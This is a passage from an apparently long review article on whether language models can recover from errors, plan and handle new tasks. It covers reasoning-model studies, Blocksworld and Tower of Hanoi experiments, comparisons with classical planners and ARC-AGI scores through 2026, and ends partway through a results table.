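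Ordinary models could sometimes recover from a mistake without being told to. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave Llama 3 the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead, but in other attempts it went along with the false statement. Going along with it isn't clearly a mistake for a model trained to continue text, since the text might be fiction.

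Reinforcement learning on checkable answers removes this ambiguity, because only a correct answer earns the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to turn an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3, into R1-Zero, without first training it on examples of worked reasoning. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score each response for correctness and format.

Unlike a model trained only to imitate human text, R1-Zero had to continue from its own mistakes during training. A response that made a mistake and then corrected it could receive the same reward as one that was right throughout, so training reinforced habits that helped the model recover.

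*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's responses grew longer and its performance improved during training. The model also began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek made several changes for the full R1. It first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

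Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have taught models when to use abilities they partly had, so the phrase "aha moment" may suggest too sudden a change. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that ordinary models already contain internal representations connected with backtracking. Models that already tended to check their work and backtrack also gained more from reinforcement learning.

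### How often reasoning models recover

A model can write "wait" without finding anything wrong. Hu and colleagues describe conflicting findings on whether such reflection helps. In one study, it rarely changed the model's first answer. But training on text that contained reflection made that first answer more accurate, so some of the benefit may come from making fewer initial mistakes.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures recovery more directly. It reports how often models reached the right answer after at least one detected failure in their reasoning, and compares reasoning models with ordinary ones trained to follow instructions. On tasks that reward step-by-step work, the reasoning models recovered two to three times as often, though only 23% of the time on one of these, VisualPuzzles. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the two kinds of model recovered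 at similar rates, and the reasoning models did better because they made fewer logical errors. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

These percentages aren't estimates of $r$ in the two-state process, because $r$ is the chance of recovery per step. They may also understate the models' ability to repair errors, because failures are more common on hard problems, which a model might get wrong anyway. But they do show that reasoning models don't usually notice and fix whatever goes wrong. When the researchers detected no failure, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time.

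*LongReasonArena* (2025) found backtracking failures in 89.2% of the wrong answers given by QwQ, an early reasoning model. The model explored too few alternatives, or kept rechecking the same passage without changing anything important. The figure leaves out answers in which backtracking worked, so it doesn't show how often QwQ's backtracking fails overall. It does suggest that a model has to learn to find a better approach as well as to reconsider its current one.

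### Errors that lead to more errors

Many models become more likely to make an error as a task goes on, contrary to LeCun's other assumption, that the risk stays constant. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

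Most of the models almost always got the first step right. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. The length of the history also mattered, but the largest models did well over 100 turns if all the earlier answers were correct. Making the models larger did not protect them from earlier errors. This may result from training on next-token prediction, since the most plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

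Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. The test therefore shows that old mistakes didn't cause new ones, but it doesn't show that the models corrected the old ones. The models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. Removing the history helped ordinary models in much the same way.

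Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six when it had to answer immediately, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps, and each step may involve many tokens. So $e$ can become very small, at least on simple arithmetic.

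Reasoning models still make more errors when a task is longer, even on the steps that a shorter task would also contain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows this with a chain of calculations. Starting from a given number, the model repeatedly multiplies by the next number in one list and adds the next number in another. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 runs when the task continued to step 48.

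Longer lists in the prompt caused most of the extra errors. When Zhao supplied the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate fell to about that of a short task. On this problem, occasionally supplying a verified result and starting a new task could prevent many of these errors. Length also affected a second model, gpt-oss-20b, which was 31.5 percentage points less likely to get the first 48 steps right when the task had 96.

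*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) suggests that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism add up and cause a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. A formula based on this idea, with just two adjustable numbers, closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, with some exceptions. If this is right, errors do accumulate in these tasks, starting before anything in the text is wrong.

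### What agents' failure rates can reveal

An agent has an advantage over a model adding up numbers, because it sees the results of its actions. The research organisation METR has tested agents on tasks, mostly in software, that take people different amounts of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

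This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord thought it suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can ruin the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But the result did not support the idea that agents were doomed, since METR's data implied that the failure rate was halving about every seven months. Ord also stressed that the fit was only approximate and might not extend to other tasks.

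In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-(t/\lambda)^k\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k = 1$ gives a constant failure rate. Every model had a $k$ below 1, typically about 0.6, so the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent with $k = 0.6$ that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. For people, $k$ was about 0.37, so their success rate fell even more slowly.

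Zhao showed that a failure rate that appears to fall during a task doesn't establish that agents recover from mistakes or settle in after the beginning, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It will complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict 22% for the two-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant for each kind of task and only appears to fall when the two kinds are combined. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

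Running the same task several times helps to separate tasks that an agent nearly always fails from tasks on which it is merely unreliable. When Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs, none of the main results clearly showed a falling failure rate, and for several leading models the rate seemed to rise. That interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, however, and the corresponding assumption was false in the calculation experiment. METR's published success rates are therefore compatible with agents recovering well from their mistakes or hardly recovering at all.

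### A million steps without an error

Another way to deal with mistakes is to catch each one before the next step depends on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake by choosing each move by a vote among separate model calls.

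Voting greatly reduces errors when they are independent. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time. With one attempt at each move, its chance of a perfect solution would be about 1 in $10^{456}$. If the system instead keeps asking until one move leads the only alternative by three votes, the chance of choosing the wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to about 99.9%.

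In practice, the model's errors weren't fully independent. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that the model tended to repeat the same mistake on them. To reduce this problem, the researchers discarded answers that showed warning signs. Voting would not help on a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on each step hardly increased the number of steps their models could carry out, but Huang and colleagues found that voting on finished answers helped with short arithmetic problems. Taking the most common of nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%, while having copies of the model debate the answer raised it to 83%.

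The million-step run contradicts any claim that a system built from autoregressive models must fail on long tasks. It is much weaker evidence about a model working alone, because the surrounding software divided up the work and counted the votes. The Tower of Hanoi also has a simple procedure for finding each move, and software can easily split it into small steps. Many tasks have no such procedure, and part of the difficulty is deciding what the steps should be.

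### Where the two claims stand

LeCun was right that errors were a serious problem in long answers from ordinary language models, and in Sinha's experiment the problem was worse than the formula implies. But $(1-e)^n$ does not hold for autoregressive models in general, because it assumes that errors are permanent, and models can repair some of their errors while still writing one token at a time. The formula remains useful for errors that nobody notices in time or that no later action can undo.

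Kambhampati's claim about self-correction was largely right for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models sometimes fixed a mistake, but they could not judge their own answers well enough for reviewing them to help reliably. The claim is wrong about autoregressive language models in general, because reinforcement learning has produced models that recover from mistakes more often without outside help, at least on some tasks. The weaker claim that self-correction is unreliable still fits the measurements from 2025 and 2026, although most of those were made on models well behind today's best.

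The largest gap in the evidence is how often agents recover from mistakes during long, realistic tasks. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) plants an unhelpful thought in a model's reasoning, lets the model continue, and compares its accuracy with and without the interference. Researchers could extend this design to agents by planting errors at known points in a run and recording how many steps the agent takes to repair them. They would need to separate errors that a tool would reveal from errors that only the model could notice, and to let some runs continue much longer than others. If most errors are repairable, success should level off as the runs get longer. A continued decline at a steady rate would mean that permanent errors are accumulating, and the rate would show how long an agent can usefully work.

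## Whether models can solve planning problems

When Kambhampati argued that language models retrieve plans instead of making them, the best models solved a little over half of his small Blocksworld problems and almost none of the disguised ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, its first reasoning model, and his group tested them within a week.

### o1 on the old problems

Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview the 600 Blocksworld problems they had used for GPT-4, along with two disguised versions. One was the usual Mystery Blocksworld, and the other used newly generated random strings in case o1's training data included the Mystery wording. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved with no example in the prompt.

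| Version | Best ordinary model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 376 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 587 |
| Mystery, misleading words | 5 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 317 |
| Mystery, random strings | 0 | 224 |

OpenAI's o1-preview solved 224 problems written in random strings, which a model that relied on familiar words to find its plans should not have been able to do. The group accepted this and described o1 as an "approximate reasoner", unlike earlier models, which it considered approximate retrievers. But o1-preview still solved 46% fewer problems with the misleading words, and 62% fewer with the random strings, than with the ordinary wording.

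The same paper strengthened the case against GPT-4. If GPT-4's only trouble with Mystery Blocksworld had been the vocabulary, a dictionary should have fixed it. The group put a full translation back into ordinary Blocksworld in the prompt, and GPT-4 still solved only 10%. (A model that starts writing its plan at once has little room to translate first, so this doesn't completely separate reading from planning.)

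Larger problems were much harder for o1-preview. It solved 26 of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. The early version seemed to have a cap on the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered its score.

A good planner should also notice when no plan exists. The group made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. o1-preview recognised 27 of them, gave an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full but necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. In the version with random strings, it recognised 16 and called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible.

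Running o1-preview cost $42.12 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and took 40 seconds per problem on the ordinary version. The planning program Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that other reasoning models also failed as problems grew larger. They used four puzzles that can be made any size: Tower of Hanoi, a Blocksworld-like stacking puzzle, a checker-swapping puzzle, and River Crossing. They tested mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and checked every move with a simulator.

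Ordinary versions of the models did at least as well as the reasoning versions on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to think less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed "generalizable reasoning capabilities".

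In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the results as strong evidence against language models, though he conceded that many people also fail at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

Critics soon found two faults in the experiment. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution. Apple had included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure.

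The other fault was that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions did not fit within the token limit. A puzzle with $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a solution for 12 disks fits at about 41,000 tokens, but one for 13 needs about 82,000 and does not. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised both points. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Claude Opus wrote most of the paper, and according to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen had meant it as a joke, but both faults it described were real.

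Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, reran the Hanoi test for *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the solution was too long to work out by hand, gave the correct general method, and then listed the moves incorrectly without reasoning through them. This would explain why the models reasoned for less time on large puzzles. Chan thought that not working out the solution by hand showed good judgement, since a person would also write a program instead.

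Apple's revised paper dropped the impossible crossings and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse remained, because it started at seven or eight disks, far below the token limit. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. Running out of tokens can't explain an illegal move that early, and Lawsen also acknowledges in the corrected text that the collapse comes well before the limit. Randomness in choosing tokens wasn't to blame either. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it never solved the eight-disk puzzle, whereas with the usual random choice it succeeded 18% of the time.

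Other groups found a similar limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) puts it at roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks, though a mistake in any one request was enough to make the whole attempt fail.

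The River Crossing results were very different. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This needs nearly 200 crossings but follows an easy routine in which two pairs go over and one pair brings the boat back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. The hardest cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, where the solutions are much shorter but very few sequences work. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat. The models Apple tested had mostly failed with three pairs in that boat, a puzzle with an 11-move solution, so not all reasoning models of the time shared that failure.

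After the corrections, Apple's best evidence was that several reasoning models of early 2025 could not carry out a long, known procedure without a mistake. That is a weakness, but Tower of Hanoi requires very little planning once the solver knows the procedure. The solver moves the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction, and makes the only other legal move in between. The failures are therefore better evidence of accumulating errors than of poor planning. The river-crossing puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat is a better test of planning, because the solver has to work out which crossings will cause trouble later.

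### Against the best planning programs

The most demanding comparison so far is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by the automated planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025). They first posted their results in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They tested DeepSeek-R1, three of OpenAI's GPT models and three versions of Google's Gemini Pro.

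One evaluation used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These were far harder than the tasks in PlanBench, where Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans in the evaluation ran to more than 1,000 steps.

Each model's prompt contained the rules and the task in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. Any valid plan counted, however long. In a second round the researchers replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string.

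The comparison included three planning programs: LAMA, a standard baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each program had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Renaming makes no difference to these programs, so they have one score per domain.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
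|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift and its passengers) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a warehouse) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
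| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total (360)** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the three programs. With the names replaced, it came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu. GPT-5 matched LAMA on the original tasks. This ability is recent. GPT-3.5 solved nothing, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 20 tasks with the original names and none with the names replaced.

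However, Gemini's lead depends heavily on the choice of domains. It came from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Using the best of the three programs in each domain would have solved 253 tasks in all, eight more than Gemini alone.

The models did worst in Rovers, where Gemini solved 16 tasks and LAMA 34. They were also behind in Sokoban, where boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one wrong push can make the task impossible. In Miconic, which involves carrying passengers by lift, the planning programs solved every task, while Gemini missed nine. The lift's logic is simple, but some tasks have hundreds of passengers, so Gemini may have failed through errors in very long plans. But GPT-5 produced one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps, far longer than the Hanoi solutions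 on which earlier models had failed.

### How much the words still matter

Corrêa and colleagues found that the stronger models generally lost a smaller share of their solved tasks when the familiar names were replaced. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%, GPT-5 26%, Gemini 3 Pro 13% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote a much longer chain of thought for the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

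The model's reasoning also showed that it sometimes recognised a domain despite the renaming, for example by noticing that a task about pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban. The researchers found that it recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport in this way, but never the other four domains. With the names changed, it solved seven fewer tasks overall in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it didn't. If it had simply been recalling how to solve familiar domains, renaming should have hurt it more where it failed to recognise them.

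Some models still depend heavily on the words used to describe a problem. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the predicates in Blocksworld. One model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% when every predicate had a new name. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and illegal actions. With full renaming, it produced about 41% fewer valid plans, compared with 6% fewer for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

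*EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models planning directly scored 0% on both disguised versions of Blocksworld, in an experiment built around open models that researchers can run on their own computers. A system that added a search procedure to one such model, Qwen3-32B, solved 74% of the problems with misleading words and 79% of those with gibberish. Kambhampati's renaming effect is therefore still easy to reproduce, but it is much weaker in the best models.

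### Two abilities instead of one

Planning involves different kinds of reasoning, which a total score can hide. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,040 questions of eight types about planning problems. Some were about single steps, such as which actions are legal now or what the situation will be after an action. Others were about the whole problem, such as which facts can ever become true, or which must be true at some point in every plan.

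In the Blocksworld problem described earlier, yellow sits on orange and the goal is to put orange on red. Whether the hand can pick up orange now is a question about a single step. A question about the whole problem is whether every plan has to clear orange at some point, and answering it requires considering all the plans, not just following one correctly.

The researchers then asked whether a single planning ability could explain which questions each model got right. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. The best simple description had two abilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and two difficulties for each question, $b_1$ and $b_2$:

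$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1-b_1)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_2-b_2)}}$$

The chances of success on the two parts multiply, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 10% chance on the second answers correctly 9% of the time, and perfecting the first part would raise this only to 10%.

Huang and colleagues called the first ability, applying the rules one step at a time, operational reasoning. It improved a lot with larger models and with chains of thought. The second, structural enumeration, is the ability to work out what is possible across the whole problem, and it hardly improved with either. Giving the models files to record the states they had visited didn't generally help.

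This division into two abilities should be treated with caution. Assuming two abilities predicted held-out answers only slightly better than assuming one (86.1% accuracy against 84.7%), although statistical measures that penalise extra complexity also favoured two. The researchers also gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of reachable states, which should have removed the need for structural enumeration. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 70% on which facts can become true, but fell from 54% to 52% on which facts must hold at some point in every plan, and rose only from 7% to 10% on which actions could ever become legal. Models are clearly weak at questions about the whole problem, but this weakness may not come from lacking a single ability.

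This study tested only open models with at most 27 billion weights, so its results may not apply to systems like Gemini 3.1 Pro. They do suggest why people have given such different answers to "can it plan?" Often a model can find a valid plan by following the rules carefully and using a sensible method. In Blocksworld, Gemini usually put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes more steps than necessary but always works. Simple methods like this can't show that a goal is impossible or that a plan is the shortest one. The comparison by Corrêa and colleagues didn't require models to show either, so a model could do very well in it and still do badly on impossible problems, as o1-preview did.

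### Guarantees, cost and familiar domains

Critics can still point out that a language model doesn't guarantee a correct plan. It can confidently return an invalid one, which a sound planning program never does. A validator can catch invalid plans, as in LLM-Modulo, but it can't show that no plan exists. Many everyday problems also have no formal description to check a plan against.

Software around a language model can guarantee that the plans it returns are valid. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a short program for each domain that chooses the next action in any situation. The surrounding software replaces any illegal action with a random legal one and reports success only when the goal holds. This system solved more competition problems than conventional planners did within the same time and memory. The programs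 also sometimes worked better when the model had seen the domain in meaningless symbols, such as "o1" in place of "dog", which is hard to explain if the model's planning knowledge is tied to familiar words.

Planning directly with a model still takes far more computing resources than classical planning. Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner, runs on one processor core and often finishes in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Classical planners also keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan, according to Corrêa and colleagues.

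Having the model write a program takes less computation, because one program can be used for every problem in a domain. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, used a validator to find errors while the model was still developing its strategy and code. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved an average of 82% of the test problems across 17 domains. Like LLM-Modulo's results, these were achieved by a complete system, including the validator.

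The critics' most serious remaining objection is that the models may have been trained on thousands of tasks from the same domains used to test them, and outside researchers couldn't rule this out. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks, but the domains were public, and Blocksworld and Sokoban have been standard examples for decades. Developers of reasoning models need many problems with checkable answers, and planning problems are easy to generate and check. Stein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reasoning models that produced plans directly still scaled less well than planning programs, especially on unseen domains.

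### Does a model retrieve or plan?

As a description of GPT-4, "retrieves but does not plan" was largely right, though GPT-4 may have done some planning in ordinary Blocksworld.

The claim that autoregressive language models cannot plan is false as a generalization. Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 231 newly generated tasks written in random strings, three fewer than a competition-winning planner. It had one attempt at each task, with no tools and no checker to correct it. It could not have remembered plans for new tasks, and text that merely resembled valid plans would have contained illegal moves.

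Retrieval may still explain where the methods come from. Gemini could have learned from its training data that putting all the blocks on the table is a good way to start. But applying a known method to a new arrangement of 300 blocks requires working out hundreds of steps that fit that arrangement, so it isn't "retrieval" in Kambhampati's original sense. Solving such a problem doesn't show that the model could find a method for a domain nobody had written about.

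To test that, researchers would need domains invented after the model's training ended, with new rules and not just new names for old ones. They would also need equally hard problems from familiar domains for comparison, because a low score might otherwise mean only that the new problems were harder. Planning research already has a suitable measure of difficulty, which estimates the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never undo anything. Debnath and colleagues found that this measure's ranking of problems closely matched their ranking by shortest plan length, with an average correlation of 0.93 across three domains.

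Each problem should appear in two versions, one in plain words and one in random strings, and some problems should be impossible to solve. A model that mainly reuses familiar methods should score much lower on the new domains, even when the problems are no harder. If the model can work out methods itself, its score should depend mostly on how hard the problems are and hardly at all on whether the domain is new.

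## Whether models can handle new kinds of task

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests to give models puzzles with rules they have never seen. In 2024, the best ordinary language model that ARC Prize tested solved 14% of the hidden puzzles in the first version. By December 2026, AI systems had scored above 85% on all three versions, and the debate had shifted to what those scores measure.

### o3 and the first version

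In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI chose two settings, which differed in how many attempts o3 made at each puzzle.

| | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 hidden puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Cost per hidden puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per hidden puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

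On the hidden puzzles, o3 wrote about 55,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, so the extra 12 points came from more attempts rather than longer reasoning in each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He thought it did so by searching through possible chains of thought, so he didn't regard it as simply a language model.

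OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles are meant to teach the format and the core knowledge. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. Even with 1,024 attempts, the early version failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find straightforward.

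### Harder puzzles of the same kind

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same coloured grids, but a solver often has to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve a puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The organisers kept a puzzle only if at least two untrained members of the public had solved it.

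Chollet had said that the new puzzles might cut o3's score to under 30%, and for a while they were hard for everyone. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03%. Its system cost only $0.20 per puzzle, because competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware. The team combined test-time training with many generated practice puzzles.

Commercial models did better at a higher price. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone and 54% inside a "refinement loop" built by the company Poetiq, which raised the cost from $0.81 to $31. The loop, like Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 system, tests each proposed solution on the example pairs and uses the errors to revise it.

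A year later, the competition entries had exceeded those figures. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private puzzles, and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. All the winning systems run offline, and anyone can download them. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

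Some much smaller networks have made the puzzles look less like a test of general intelligence. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7 million weights that scored 45% on the first version and 8% on the second. Another, with 76,000 weights and no earlier training, scored 20% on the first version by learning each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples. In 2026 a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard. Networks this small have hardly any general knowledge, so a moderate score on the puzzles doesn't require much of it.

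### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize also found that at least one leading model had learned about the test in training. Its prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think presented the grids as digits and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits, so ARC material must have been well represented in its training data.

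Gemini could have learned from similar puzzles without memorising the hidden answers. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, have it solve them, check the solutions with a program and train the model on the reasoning that worked. If this were repeated millions of times, most of the hidden puzzles would closely resemble one in the training data. ARC Prize believed that something like this was helping models on both versions, whether or not developers intended it, but couldn't measure how much.

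Scores on the first two versions therefore show that models can work out a new rule in a familiar kind of puzzle, but they are weaker evidence that models can handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. ARC Prize published 25 of them and kept 110 back. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts. The player doesn't know what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win.

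ARC Prize wanted to test four abilities:

- **Exploration:** acting in order to find out how the game works.
- **Modelling:** turning what happened into rules that predict what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting:** working out what would count as winning.
- **Planning and execution:** finding a series of actions that reaches the goal, and changing course after a surprise.

The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, which later levels combine with others. The games use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If so, the two games were probably too alike. The designers also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

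The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanisms, so that practising on the public games would help less.

A model can't get a good score by eventually stumbling on the answer. For each level it completes, the score is

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a typical successful person needed}}{\text{actions the model needed}}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for doing better than people. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. At that point an official run stops. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes only the first three of five levels can get at most 40% for the game. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions.

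Most people would score below 100%. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted the game if at least two of them finished every level. The benchmark for the number of actions is based only on people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The table gives scores on the hidden games. The "provider's settings" column shows scores from runs that used the model maker's own way of managing the model's memory.

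| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
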